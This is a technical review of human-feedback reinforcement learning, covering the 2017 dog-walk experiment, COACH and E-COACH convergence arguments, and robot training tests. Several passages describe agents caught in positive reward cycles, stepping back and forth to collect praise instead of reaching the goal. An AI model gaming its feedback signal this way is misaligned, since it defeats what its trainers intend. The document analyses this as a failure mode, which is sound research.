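Each participant watched three walks from the same starting tile. The researchers scripted the walks, so feedback did not affect the dog's behaviour. In every group, the dog took the detour on the third walk. Participants in the "improving" group had first seen two walks by a bad dog, those in the "steady" group two by an alright dog, and those in the "degrading" group two by a good dog.

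The experiment measured how people responded to the first step of the third walk, when the dog moved left. By then everyone had watched two complete walks and was judging the same move from the same tile. In Fido's yard, that step is also the only mistake on the detour, since the remaining steps are the fastest way home from there that avoids the garden. If feedback depends only on the action, the three groups should have responded alike.

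### Praise from one group, scolding from the other two

| Group | First two walks | Mean response | Median | Standard deviation | Test against zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | Through the green tiles | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 | Z = 1.71, p < 0.05, one-sided |
| Steady | Detour | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 | Z = −3.15, p < 0.01, two-sided |
| Degrading | Shortest clean path | −10.8 | −18.0 | 20.7 | Z = −2.33, p < 0.05, one-sided |

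The last column gives the result of a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether a group's responses lean to one side of zero. A second test compared all three groups and found a difference among them (p < 0.01). In pairwise tests, corrected for multiple comparisons, the improving group differed from each of the others (p < 0.01 for both), while the steady and degrading groups did not differ significantly from each other.

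The improving and steady groups differ by 28 points on a 100-point scale, more than one standard deviation. Ho and colleagues used a similar slider for their virtual dogs, with praise halfway between doing nothing and giving treats. If the labels were in the same places here, the typical trainer praised the improving dog for stepping left and scolded the steady dog for the same step.

Some people in the improving group scolded the dog even though it had just stopped trampling the garden. Half of the responses were 24 or higher, but the mean was only 9.8, so the other half must have averaged about −4 or lower. Those who scolded it may have been marking each step right or wrong, as the label interpretation assumes.

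### Why a change of sign is stronger evidence than a decline

MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue could explain tapering, but it cannot easily explain the new result. Every participant had watched the same number of walks, so the groups should have been equally tired, and being tired gives a trainer no reason to praise a step they would otherwise scold.

Random labelling errors cannot explain this either. If the step to the left is truly "wrong", at least half of the improving group mislabelled it, and if it is truly "right", at least half of the steady and degrading groups did. Loftin and colleagues had estimated that trainers make mistakes in fewer than one response in ten. A fixed reward for the step also fails, because it would have to be positive for the improving group and negative for the other two.

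This reasoning assumes that the three groups contained similar people. The paper says only that each participant "was placed" in a condition, not that the assignment was random, although random assignment is normal in such experiments.

### Weak points in the design

Neither the published paper nor the earlier preprint, which reports the same data under the labels "bad", "alright" and "good", gives the number of participants. A Z of −3.15 on this test needs at least about 13 people who moved the slider off zero. If the responses were roughly normal, the means and standard deviations suggest roughly 15 to 30 people in each group. Groups of that size can reveal a large difference, such as the one between the improving and steady groups, but could easily miss a moderate one. The lack of a significant difference between the steady and degrading groups is therefore weak evidence that trainers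 treated them alike.

The claim that the improving group gave praise on average rests on a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in one direction only. The researchers had planned this test and predicted the direction, so their choice is defensible. With a two-sided test, the p-value would rise from about 0.04 to about 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The degrading group's p-value would still be below the threshold, at about 0.02. The comparison between groups does not depend on this choice. The claim that a dog's history affected the feedback is therefore well supported, but it is less certain that the improving dog received praise on average rather than nearly neutral feedback.

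It is also unclear which aspect of the dog's history mattered. The steady and degrading dogs had both avoided the green tiles from the start, and trainers scolded both. Only the improving dog had been walking on them. The results therefore distinguish a dog that has just stopped doing something forbidden from dogs that never did it, but they give no evidence that trainers respond to finer differences in past behaviour. The steady dog received a harsher average response than the degrading one, although exact advantage feedback would have given it zero. This may have been because the steady dog was making the same mistake for the third time, despite whatever feedback its trainer had given after the first two.

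Telling participants how skilled the dog was also made their job easier. A trainer ordinarily has to work out the learner's policy by watching it, and MacGlashan and colleagues leave the questions of how people do this, and how accurately, to later research. The workers who trained dogs for Ho and colleagues could judge a dog's ability by watching it, so people may not need the hint. But a participant who hears that a dog is "bad" and sees what "alright" looks like may also be more inclined to look for progress and praise it.

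Two other explanations would account for the same responses without trainers estimating the dog's policy. First, people may rate each step relative to their own recent ratings. Someone who has just given several harsh responses to garden steps may move the slider to the positive side to show that this step is different. Resetting the slider makes this less likely but does not rule it out. Second, trainers may lower their standards for a weak learner, so that any route around the garden counts as correct for a bad dog. Feedback would then label behaviour by a standard that depends on the learner. Knox, Fasel and Stone had already suggested, from their work with TAMER, that the range of behaviour a trainer accepts may widen or narrow. Both explanations still contradict algorithms that assume fixed feedback, but neither implies that the feedback measures advantage.

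This result comes from one step in one small task, judged by online workers. The participants rated every step of all three walks, but the paper reports only this response.

### What animal trainers do on purpose

MacGlashan and colleagues connect their result to professional behaviour analysis, the study of how consequences change behaviour. They list three practices that trainers learn, citing a 2011 textbook by Raymond Miltenberger, and explain in the preprint what each is good for.

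- **Tapering**, the gradual fading of praise that they call "diminishing returns", saves the trainer effort and removes the need for a formal end to training.
- **Differential feedback** means varying the strength of the response with the size of the improvement or deterioration. A dog that has always trampled the garden would earn more for its first walk along the direct path than for its first detour. This draws the learner's attention to the behaviour that matters most and conveys some urgency.
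- **Successive approximation**, in which praise for an improvement later turns to scolding, gives the learner a direction to follow at every stage, even when there are too many possible policies to search through.

All three make feedback depend on the learner's current behaviour, so an algorithm that assumes fixed feedback cannot make proper use of them. However, the textbook is evidence only of what trainers are taught, and the Mechanical Turk experiment tested only part of what untrained people do. It did not measure whether people taper their praise for the good route as a dog masters it, though Ho and colleagues did find that rewards declined over several days of training. It also did not measure differential feedback, which would require dogs with the same history to improve by different amounts.

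The result comes closest to successive approximation, but the experiment compared different people at a single moment. Trainers who met different dogs reacted differently to the detour. No participant praised a dog for it and later scolded the same dog, so the experiment did not directly test whether one trainer would reverse as one dog improved.

In *Social is special*, published the same year, Ho and colleagues describe how difficult successive approximation can be when the learner treats feedback as reward. Their example is a pigeon learning to peck a button and then eat from a food hopper. The trainer gives it food at each stage, starting with any move towards the button and ending when the pigeon is near enough to the hopper to feed itself. The pigeon cannot tell whether a piece of food was for its last step or for flapping its wings three seconds earlier. Rewarding each step towards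 the button also creates a positive reward cycle. The trainer has to foresee such cycles and punish every backward move, which quickly becomes more work as the task gets longer. Ho and colleagues conclude that this kind of teaching does not come naturally to people.

That seems to conflict with the Mechanical Turk result, although the two papers share three researchers. But the two tasks require different skills. To teach the pigeon, a trainer must design a sequence of rewards that a reward-maximizing learner cannot exploit. To praise an improving dog, a trainer only has to notice that it is doing better than last time. People could easily be bad at designing such rewards but good at noticing improvement. In an everyday example from Ho and colleagues, a mother smiles and encourages her toddler, Maria, as she struggles to open a box. The researchers expect Maria to understand the smile as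 a sign that she is making progress.

### Later evidence

No later study, up to October 2026, seems to have directly replicated the three-group experiment by having people judge an identical action from a robot, game-playing agent or language model whose earlier behaviour differed between groups.

The closest later evidence comes from video games. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) suspected that people reward an agent for exploring early in training and later penalize the same exploration because they expect the agent to head for the goal. They used recordings of 50 people who had trained agents for 5 minutes in a bowling game and 10 minutes each in a treasure hunt and hide and seek. Each response was a number from −1 to 1, attached to a clip of three images and the agent's actions. Ji and Chen used a pretrained image model to place similar clips close together on a map, and coloured each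 clip by its feedback.

Neighbouring clips often had very different colours, especially in the treasure hunt and hide and seek, so people had given similar behaviour quite different scores. Ji and Chen take this as support for their hypothesis. But the colours show only the feedback and not when it was given, so they cannot distinguish rising standards from careless or inconsistent scoring. Two clips that look alike to an image model may also differ in something the trainer cared about, such as whether the agent had already searched that part of the map. A stricter check would test whether similar clips received systematically lower scores later in training. Even then, the agent's skill and the trainer's tiredness would have increased together, whereas the dog experiment kept training length the same for everyone.

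Researchers often treat it as settled that human feedback is policy-dependent. The August 2026 review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* cites the 2017 paper as having shown this, and adds that such feedback is better represented as an advantage than as a reward. It does not assume that the same distinction applies to other signals that compare an agent with its current behaviour. The review summarizes the 2017 finding as a tendency to reward improvement relative to the learner's competence rather than absolute performance. The improving group's responses fit that description, but responses to one step in one grid cannot support such a broad claim.

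## 2017 to 2021: COACH treats feedback as advantage, and what its convergence proof covers

Some reinforcement-learning algorithms estimate how much better an action was than the agent's usual behaviour. If trainers judge actions in the same way, their feedback could replace that estimate. MacGlashan and colleagues built COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) on this idea. "Convergent" refers to a mathematical guarantee that the agent's policy will settle where no small change would improve it, provided that the trainer's feedback meets a certain condition.

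### Replacing the critic with a person

A policy gradient algorithm stores the policy as a set of adjustable numbers, θ. It changes them a little at a time in whatever direction raises the expected return, ρ, most steeply. Mathematicians write this direction as ∇ρ. In 1999, Richard Sutton and colleagues proved a formula for it, the policy gradient theorem:

∇ρ = Σ d(s) Σ ∇π(s, a) Q(s, a), summing over the states s and, within each, the actions a.

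Here d(s) measures how often the agent visits state s, with later visits counting for less if there is a discount. ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to change θ to make action a more likely in state s. The formula weights each action's direction by the action's value. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the more valuable actions become more likely at the expense of the others.

An agent can't compute this sum directly, because it takes only one action at a time. It can estimate the sum by making a small change after each action:

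Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a),

where α is the learning rate and f is a signal that equals Q(s, a) on average. The division by π(s, a) corrects for repetition. Without it, the agent would strengthen its habits simply because it performs them more often.

The theorem still holds if f is the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), and ordinary actor-critic algorithms use this version. The "actor" is the policy. The "critic" is a running estimate of V, and after each step it produces an error:

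δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where r is the reward and s′ is the new state. The first two terms average out to Q(s, a), so if the critic's estimate of V is right, δ averages out to the advantage. Suppose the dog in the yard always tramples the garden, so that V is 1 at the starting tile. One day it steps left and is sure to finish the detour properly. The step costs half a point and the rest of the detour is worth 2.5, so δ = −0.5 + 2.5 − 1 = +1. This is the advantage of the detour for a habitual trampler.

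COACH keeps the actor but removes the critic, so f now comes from the trainer. The agent needs no task reward or estimate of V, because the trainer is assumed to have both in mind. The agent learns to increase the return as the trainer sees it.

### What one word of praise changes

In their grid experiments, MacGlashan and colleagues gave the agent a number θ(s, a) for each action in each state, its preference for that action. A softmax rule turned the preferences into probabilities:

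π(s, a) = e^θ(s, a) / Σ e^θ(s, b), summing over all the actions b.

With this rule, feedback f changes the preference for the action just taken, a, by α × f × (1 − π(s, a)), where π(s, a) is the probability of that action in state s. The preference for every other action b changes by −α × f × π(s, b).

Suppose the dog is equally likely to make any of its three moves from the starting tile. It moves up, and its owner praises it with f = +1. With the paper's learning rate of 0.05, the preference for "up" rises by 0.05 × 2/3 = 0.033, and the preferences for the other two moves fall by 0.05 × 1/3 = 0.017 each. The probability of "up" rises from 0.333 to 0.345. If the dog already went up 99 times out of 100, the same praise would raise the preference by only 0.0005.

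If the owner gave +1 every time the dog stepped up, the probability of stepping up would rise from one third to 0.9 after about 150 of these signals, and to 0.99 after about 1,400.

### Why a harsh trainer does no harm on average

MacGlashan and colleagues state the condition for convergence in one line. On average, the feedback must equal

Q(s, a) − v(s),

where v(s) can be any quantity that does not depend on the action. Setting v to zero gives the action value, and setting it to V gives the advantage. A trainer who is always too strict or too generous also meets the condition, as long as the excess is the same for every action in a given state.

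The excess cancels because the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the owner scolds the dog with −1 whatever step it takes. The preference for each step falls by 0.033 the one time in three that the dog takes it and rises by 0.017 the two times in three that it takes another, so the average change is zero.

The first three rows of the table show an owner whose feedback equals the exact advantage, one who adds 2 points to every response and one who subtracts 2. The dog takes each step equally often, and all three owners teach it the same thing on average. The condition is not met in the last row.

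| Trainer | Average feedback for up, left, right | Average change in preference for up, left, right |
|---|---|---|
| Exact advantage | +1, 0, −1 | +0.017, 0, −0.017 |
| Generous (2 points added) | +3, +2, +1 | +0.017, 0, −0.017 |
| Harsh (2 points subtracted) | −1, −2, −3 | +0.017, 0, −0.017 |
| Generous, but silent after three direct steps in four | +0.75, +2, +1 | −0.008, +0.013, −0.004 |

Learning can take a different course even when the averages are the same. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) simulated an agent choosing between three options worth 1, 0.7 and 0. When the feedback was shifted upwards, some runs settled on the second-best option. When it was shifted downwards by the same amount, every run ended on the best one, although sometimes slowly. Generous feedback makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever it tried first, good or bad, while harsh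 feedback makes it try something else.

This experiment used natural policy gradient, a more aggressive relative of COACH's rule. For the ordinary rule, Chung and colleagues proved that an agent choosing between two options will eventually find the better one, but in their simulations it could stay near the worse one for a long time when the feedback was too generous. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) adds that subtracting V helps natural policy gradient mainly by making the updates less aggressive. A trainer who gives the advantage should therefore be safer than one who gives Q, although both meet COACH's condition. The trainers in Sophie's Kitchen and the Tetris experiments gave more praise than scolding, which is the riskier error.

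### Why the guarantee is only local

A policy gradient algorithm improves a policy through small changes, so it can stop at a local optimum, where every small change makes the policy worse overall although a very different policy would do better. Local optima can arise when many situations share the same parameters θ. COACH's robot, for instance, computed its preferences from features of a camera image, so a change that improved its behaviour in one place could spoil it in another.

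Theorists have since proved a stronger result than MacGlashan and colleagues claimed. When every state has its own preferences, as in the grid, an agent with a softmax policy and exact advantages converges to the best possible policy, though it may take a very long time. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) bounds the shortfall after t updates, for a single choice with rewards between 0 and 1, by 5 / (t × c²), where c is the lowest probability the agent has ever given the best action. If c is 1/3, the bound guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.1 after 450 updates. If c is 0.01, the same guarantee requires 500,000 updates.

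These are worst cases, but learning can also be slow in simulations. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, started an agent with probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94 for actions worth 1, 0.9 and 0.1. Even with exact advantages, it needed more than 7,000 updates to escape from a wrong choice. On average, each preference changes in proportion to π(s, a) × A(s, a), so the preference for an excellent action barely increases if the agent almost never takes it.

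### Can a trainer meet the condition?

A trainer can only estimate the agent's policy by watching the agent. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) points out that researchers have studied how agents learn from people more than they have studied whether people can tell that an agent has learned.

A mistake about the policy does no harm in COACH if it shifts the feedback for every action at a tile equally. Suppose the dog now usually takes the direct path, but the owner still thinks of it as a habitual trampler. The owner's outdated V makes every response at the starting tile too generous by the same amount, and the excess cancels. The trainer therefore does not need to keep up with the agent's progress at the tile where the agent is choosing. The change from praise to scolding that MacGlashan and colleagues found in their dog experiment would not affect COACH either, if trainers shifted their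 responses to every action equally.

A trainer's mistake about what the agent will do next is more serious, because it changes the feedback for each action by a different amount. For example, a path along a cliff edge is the best route only for a walker who doesn't slip. A trainer who overestimates the walker will praise the first step onto that path, although the step's Q for this walker is low. Feedback that assumes perfect behaviour later on is not Q for the agent's current policy, so the convergence guarantee no longer applies.

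Silence can also break the condition. COACH treats silence as f = 0, which leaves the policy unchanged. If the trainer misses responses at random, learning slows but keeps its direction. Selective silence can reverse the direction, as the last row of the table shows. A generous owner who takes the direct path for granted and praises it only one time in four gives it less praise on average than the detour, so the dog's preference for the direct path falls. Under exact advantage feedback, fading praise is correct because praise for the alternatives fades too. It does harm when the trainer stops praising the right action but keeps praising the wrong ones.

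A trainer who responds only to improvements should do well. If the trainer gives the exact advantage when it is positive and no feedback otherwise, COACH's average update is identical to that of an algorithm Mei and Osband studied, which ignores every action with a negative advantage. They prove that this algorithm reaches the best policy when each state has its own action preferences, and that it escapes much faster than the ordinary rule when the policy strongly favors a wrong action. They studied ordinary rewards, but the arithmetic is the same. A related version of their method can get stuck when states share preferences.

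An owner who only scolds is a worse teacher. If the dog takes the direct path one time in a hundred and otherwise detours, it learns to prefer the direct path a hundred times more slowly than with full advantage feedback. The owner is silent when the dog takes the direct path, and scolds it only very mildly for the detour because the detour is barely worse than the dog's average. Few trainers in the studies by Loftin and colleagues mostly scolded.

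The condition concerns averages, so inconsistent feedback, like the scores in the recordings that Ji and Chen examined, does not by itself violate it. COACH could average out the variation if it were unrelated to the agent's choices, but the recordings do not show whether it was.

Coarse signals violate the assumption that feedback equals the advantage. A trainer with one button for praise and one for scolding gives a dog that habitually tramples the same +1 for the detour as for the direct path, even though their advantages are 1 and 2. This feedback still points towards improvement, and it distinguishes the two routes once the dog's average performance rises above the value of the detour, but the convergence proof does not cover it.

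### Real-time COACH, step by step

The basic rule assumes one response to each action. A robot that acts thirty times a second gives its trainer no chance to do that, so MacGlashan and colleagues also designed real-time COACH. It uses eligibility traces, which are running records of recent actions in which older ones gradually fade. A decay factor, λ, between 0 and 1 sets how quickly they fade. The program starts with empty traces and then repeats four steps:

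1. The agent draws an action from its current policy and carries it out.
2. It observes the new state, adds up the signals that have arrived since the last step, and notes which trace the trainer has chosen.
3. It multiplies each trace by its own λ and adds ∇π/π for the action it took d steps earlier.
4. It changes θ by α × the summed feedback × the chosen trace.

Adding up the feedback signals lets a trainer express strength with simple buttons, since three quick presses count three times as much as one. MacGlashan and colleagues took this method from Knox and Stone. The eligibility trace determines how far back the feedback reaches, and the trainer can choose it separately or use buttons that are each tied to a particular trace.

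Each time step on the robot lasted 33 milliseconds. The +1 and −1 buttons used λ = 0.95, so an action from a second earlier received about a fifth of the credit given to the newest one. The +4 button used λ = 0.9999, so an action from two minutes earlier received about 70% as much credit as the newest one. The trainer could therefore press +4 to praise a whole sequence of behaviour.

The delay d accounts for human reaction time. MacGlashan and colleagues cite an estimate that people respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are reacting to, which is 6 to 24 of the robot's steps. They set d to 6, the low end of that range, and relied on the trace to cover slower responses. If the trainer took 0.8 seconds, the intended action would get a weight of 0.4, less than each of the 18 actions that followed it. This matters little if the robot was turning the same way the whole time, but a lot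 if it had just changed direction.

The right delay also varies between settings. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found that a delay of just over a second worked for their trainers in Minecraft. *GUIDE* (2024) notes that studies report inconsistent values and uses one constant delay throughout.

### E-COACH and its three proofs

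The 2017 convergence argument covers the basic rule, in which each piece of feedback affects one action. Shah and colleagues analysed the version with an eligibility trace and asked whether it also works when the trainer gives the task reward or right-or-wrong labels instead of advantages. They argued that the original COACH can learn a poor policy because it does not weight its updates by the discount factor γ.

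Shah and colleagues give an example with five states in a row, where the agent starts in the middle. Going left earns 4 points and then 10, while going right earns 10 at once. With a discount factor of γ, going left is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is better only when γ is above 0.6. They say that COACH behaves as if γ were 1 and would always prefer left.

The trace can provide some of the discounting, which weakens the example as an objection to COACH. If the programmer sets λ equal to γ, COACH credits the first step left with 4 + 10γ and chooses correctly. Shah and colleagues accept that λ can discount later rewards, but they still object that COACH gives a decision on the tenth step as much weight as one on the first, whereas d(s) in the policy gradient theorem gives later decisions less.

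Their variant, E-COACH (episodic COACH), divides training into episodes, such as single walks to the house, and clears the trace at the start of each. The trace no longer fades within an episode, as if λ were 1. E-COACH instead multiplies each update by γ^t, where t is the number of steps since the episode began. Shah and colleagues give a convergence proof for each kind of feedback.

If the trainer gives the task reward, E-COACH credits each reward to every earlier decision in the episode, so each decision receives all the rewards that followed it, which is the return. On the direct path, the dog's four steps earn −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 4.5 points. With γ = 1, the steps receive credit for 3, 3.5, 4 and 4.5 points. These are the Q values, so E-COACH makes the same average update as REINFORCE, a standard policy gradient algorithm that updates from the return at the end of each episode. This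 equivalence assumes the policy stays fixed during an episode, but E-COACH changes it after every step. The difference should be slight with a small learning rate.

If the trainer gives 1 for an action that matches the target policy and 0 otherwise, the proof treats these labels as the rewards of a second, imaginary task. An agent that always matches the target earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, and each mismatch removes one term, so the target policy is the best policy in the imaginary task. Shah and colleagues then show that a policy close to the best one in the imaginary task is also close to the best one in the real task.

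This proof has two weak points. It assumes that E-COACH finds a policy close to the best one, but the proof for reward shows only that it reaches a local optimum or a saddle point, a flat spot that is not a peak. It also sums an endless run of labels, which doesn't fit a task that ends when the agent succeeds. On the tile next to the house, going in earns the dog one label and ends the walk. Stepping back and forward forever earns γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + …, which is about 4.7 when γ = 0.9. The positive reward cycle returns because E-COACH's trace adds up labels from different tiles, and for any γ above about 0.62 the dog collects a higher total by staying outside.

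If the trainer gives advantages, the trace also credits earlier decisions with later feedback, but that feedback averages zero because advantages average zero over the actions the agent's policy chooses. On average, each decision receives credit only for its own advantage, as in the basic rule.

The trace makes COACH sensitive to overly generous feedback. Suppose the owner adds 0.6 points to every response. In the basic rule, the excess cancels at each tile. With E-COACH's trace and γ = 1, the first step is also credited with the excess from every later step, which favors longer walks. The direct path is then worth 3 + 4 × 0.6 = 5.4 and the detour 2 + 6 × 0.6 = 5.6. The dog learns to take the detour, and it would score even higher by pacing back and forth. Real-time COACH has the same weakness to the extent that its traces reach back over many steps.

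The paper is inconsistent about how the original COACH handles advantage feedback. The abstract says that it can behave suboptimally under all three types of feedback, but a later section says that it should converge under advantage feedback, as MacGlashan and colleagues argued. The later section is right for an agent with separate preferences for every state, because the missing discount weight γ^t changes only how fast the policy changes in each state. When states share parameters, the weights can affect the final policy. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) finds that the error from dropping them is at most proportional to 1 − γ, so it is small when γ is close to 1.

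Most modern policy gradient algorithms drop the same weights to improve stability and reduce noise, and lose some theoretical guarantees as a result, according to *A Coupled Flow Approach to Imitation Learning* (2023). E-COACH restores the weights, but with γ = 0.9 it gives feedback on the fiftieth step half a per cent of the weight it gives feedback on the first, so a trainer's scolding late in a long episode would have little effect.

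Shah and colleagues tested E-COACH, TAMER and Q-learning on a ten-by-ten grid with simulated feedback of each type. They ran each algorithm ten times for 150 episodes of at most 1,000 steps. E-COACH and Q-learning reached high task rewards with all three types of feedback, while TAMER did badly with task reward and had difficulty with advantage. The learners did not get trapped in the loops that labels can create, possibly because they had not explored enough to find them. The comparison did not include the original COACH, so it does not show that E-COACH improves on it.

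### When a confident agent shrugs off a scolding

COACH scales feedback by the policy gradient, so praise barely changes an agent that is almost certain to take an action. This is useful if the action is right, but criticism has just as little effect if the action is wrong. Najar and colleagues predicted that this scaling would make it harder for a trainer to correct a policy whose probabilities are close to 0 or 1. They suggested that this could happen when an agent also learns from task rewards, but left the test for future work.

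The prediction needs a small amendment because COACH divides by π, so feedback on a very unlikely action has almost its full effect when the agent takes it. The trainer struggles to discourage an action that the agent keeps repeating. Suppose the dog takes the detour with probability 0.99 and splits the rest equally between its other two steps. With a learning rate of 0.05 and a scolding of −1 for every detour, its owner would need about 1,370 scoldings to lower that probability to one half. Praising the direct path would work much better, but the dog takes it only about once in 200 tries.

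Najar and colleagues use a simpler rule for a robot that learns from both rewards and feedback. It adds the feedback directly to the preference for the chosen action, without scaling:

θ(s, a) ← θ(s, a) + α × f.

Under this rule, the owner would need 92 scoldings instead of 1,370.

The drawback is that a constant excess in the feedback no longer cancels. If an owner gives +1 for everything, each action's preference rises in proportion to how often the dog takes it, so the dog's most frequent action gains the most, whether or not it is a good one. The two rules' average updates differ only when the feedback contains an excess. Exact advantage feedback has none, because advantages average to zero under the dog's current policy.

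COACH tolerates harsh trainers and responds slowly to correction for the same reason. If the dog almost always takes the detour and its owner always scolds it for doing so, the feedback looks the same whether the owner dislikes the detour or scolds everything. COACH responds as if the owner scolds everything until it gets feedback on the other steps, whereas the unscaled rule responds as if the owner dislikes the detour.

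Exact advantage feedback would rarely create this problem, because praise for the detour would fade before the dog became so attached to it. But people keep praising actions the learner has already mastered, as the workers who trained dogs for Ho and colleagues did. A trainer who uses successive approximation with COACH should therefore move to the next stage before the current one becomes a fixed habit.

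Some evidence suggests the problem occurs in practice. Arumugam and colleagues reported that the original COACH sometimes became "locked" into repeating one action, and that no amount of feedback could change this. They suspected the cause was mapping a detailed image to a few actions, but the muted update would have the same effect.

MacGlashan and colleagues had also dropped the scaled rule for their robot and changed its action preferences directly, because the robot then learned more quickly which action to take in response to what it saw. Their convergence argument covers this version only if the trainer's feedback has no constant excess, and their trainer used only buttons worth +1, +4 and −1.

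## 2017: what goes wrong when policy-dependent feedback is optimized as a fixed reward

MacGlashan and colleagues followed their dog experiment with two tests of what happens when an algorithm misinterprets its trainer. In the first, they ran Q-learning, TAMER and COACH with the same simulated trainers. In the second, one of the researchers taught a robot using TAMER and COACH. The tests and some arithmetic distinguish three faults. A good action can lose value as praise for it fades, an agent can keep valuing a stopgap because of early praise after it stops being useful, and an agent can go in circles to keep collecting praise.

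### Three algorithms cross a grid

The grid was eight tiles wide and five high. The agent started in one corner and earned 5 points for reaching the other end of the same edge. It lost 1 point for each of the six tiles in between that it stepped on, so the best route took nine steps and went around them, much as Fido's owner wants him to go around the garden.

MacGlashan and colleagues simulated three kinds of feedback. "Task" feedback gave points only for the goal and the forbidden tiles. "Action" feedback added +1 to those points whenever the agent's move matched an optimal policy. "Improvement" feedback was the exact advantage of each action under the agent's current policy.

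Each algorithm ran 99 times with each kind of feedback. The researchers recorded the median number of steps the agent took to reach the goal and cut off any attempt after 1,000 steps. COACH used its basic rule, without an eligibility trace.

| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Did best | Could fail to learn | Did poorly |
| Action | Failed, going in cycles | Did best | Did almost as well as TAMER |
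| Improvement | Did poorly for most of training; 14% of runs still did badly after 100 attempts | Did very badly at first; 29% of runs never improved | Did best |

The task result occurs because the 5 points arrive only on the last step, and neither TAMER nor COACH without a trace passes credit back to the eight steps before it.

Under action feedback, Q-learning ran into a positive reward cycle. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that kept stepping forward for +1 and back for 0 could expect a return of 1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + …, or about 50. Walking to the goal earned at most 14. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent would have entered the goal, because from the last tile the goal was worth at least 5 and stepping back and forth was worth only 4.7.

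The Q-learning agent's difficulty with improvement feedback probably has a different cause. It always took the action with the highest estimated value, choosing at random only to break ties. When one action had the highest estimate in a state, the agent took it with probability 1, so V equalled that action's Q and its advantage was exactly 0. The agent therefore received zero feedback for that action whether it was good or bad. A COACH agent always gives every action some probability, so a bad action it usually takes still receives slightly negative feedback.

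The two failure rates measure different things, so they do not show that TAMER did worse than Q-learning. The 14% is the share of runs that still did badly at the end of training, and the 29% is the share that timed out on all 100 attempts. TAMER's median run caught up with COACH after about ten attempts.

### What the comparison leaves open

Simulated trainers make the results clean but limit what we can conclude about people. COACH assumes improvement feedback, which the simulation could calculate because it had access to the agent's policy, whereas a person can only guess the policy. Zhang and colleagues conclude from the comparison that an algorithm's convergence depends critically on whether the trainer gives the kind of feedback the algorithm assumes. They suggest building algorithms that infer which kind of feedback a trainer is giving.

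The grid also used a simplified version of TAMER, which left out the error correction in Knox and Stone's original rule and added a fifth of each signal to the estimate for the action that received it. The estimate was therefore a running total, which kept old praise that the original rule would gradually overwrite. Any praise, however faint, also raised the total, so the grid could not reproduce the unlearning that MacGlashan and colleagues later demonstrated on the robot.

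COACH's failure on task feedback qualifies the paper's claim that it "learns robustly in the face of multiple feedback strategies". In a follow-up run with a trace (λ = 0.9), COACH learned reasonable behaviour from task feedback, though more slowly than Q-learning. But the paper reports no setting of COACH that did well with all three kinds of feedback. The good results with action feedback came from λ = 0, and a trace adds up labels from different tiles, which is how positive reward cycles arise.

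The comparison left out Advise and SABL, so it gives no direct evidence about the label interpretation's best algorithms. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) says it remains unclear how COACH compares with other versions of TAMER, including an actor-critic version and versions that also learn from a task reward.

Shah and colleagues found that their Q-learning agents coped well with advantage feedback, and point out that the learner can at least tell from an advantage which way its estimate should move. But a change in the policy changes the feedback, which changes the policy again, so the two have to settle together. They suspect that gradually reducing the learning rate would help, but have not proved it. They also cite the 2017 comparison as a case where TAMER did well with advantage feedback, which is true of its median run but not of the 29% of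 runs that never improved.

### Teaching a robot to follow a ball

The second test used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. At each step it moved forward, moved backward, turned left, turned right or did nothing. The trainer gave feedback with the buttons on a Nintendo Wii controller.

The robot's environment contained a pink ball, which the trainer could move, and a fixed cylinder with an orange top. The program reduced each camera image to features describing roughly where each colour appeared and how close it was. The trainer could not see these features, just as an animal trainer cannot see what the animal perceives.

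The trainer taught five behaviours:

- **Push–pull:** approach the ball when it is far away and back off when it is near.
- **Hide:** back away from the ball when it is near and turn away when it is far.
- **Ball following:** go to the ball.
- **Alternate:** go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder.
- **Cylinder navigation:** go to the cylinder.

With COACH, the robot learned each behaviour in under two minutes, including the time the trainer spent checking that it worked. With TAMER, it learned the first three but failed to learn the last two, which the trainer tried to teach by building on simpler lessons.

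For "alternate", the trainer taught the robot to approach the ball and turn away once it was close, then to do the same with the cylinder. When both objects were present, the COACH robot travelled between them. The TAMER robot forgot part of what it had learned about the ball while learning about the cylinder, and drifted off course when it was time to go back.

For "cylinder navigation", the trainer used lure training, an animal-training method in which the animal first learns to follow an object and the trainer then uses the object to lead it through something harder. The trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, led it to the cylinder, and pressed the +4 button. Because that button had a long trace, one press strengthened the whole sequence of turning to face the cylinder, moving towards it and stopping there. The cylinder had been in the camera's view throughout, so the robot could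 afterwards find it without the ball.

TAMER's failure with the lure is weaker evidence about policy-dependent feedback than its forgetting in "alternate". TAMER shared each signal among actions from the previous 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, about 18 steps, so no single press could reward the whole trip. An algorithm that interpreted feedback as advantage could fail the same way if its trace were too short.

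The study is a demonstration, and MacGlashan and colleagues call its results qualitative. The only trainer was a coauthor who knew what kind of feedback COACH was designed for and used fading praise throughout. The paper doesn't report scores or the number of attempts. A trainer more used to TAMER might have kept praising at full strength and seen less forgetting.

### How praise for staying made the robot move

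MacGlashan and colleagues suspected that TAMER forgot because it treats each signal as a sample of a fixed function, and they built a scenario to show this. The robot was supposed to stay still whenever it could see the ball and move forward if it saw only the cylinder. The trainer first taught it to stay by the ball with many rapid presses, which the program added up into a strong signal, and then taught it to approach the cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot stayed. When the trainer rewarded it with a single press, it moved forward. MacGlashan and colleagues report that TAMER consistently unlearned the behavior in this scenario.

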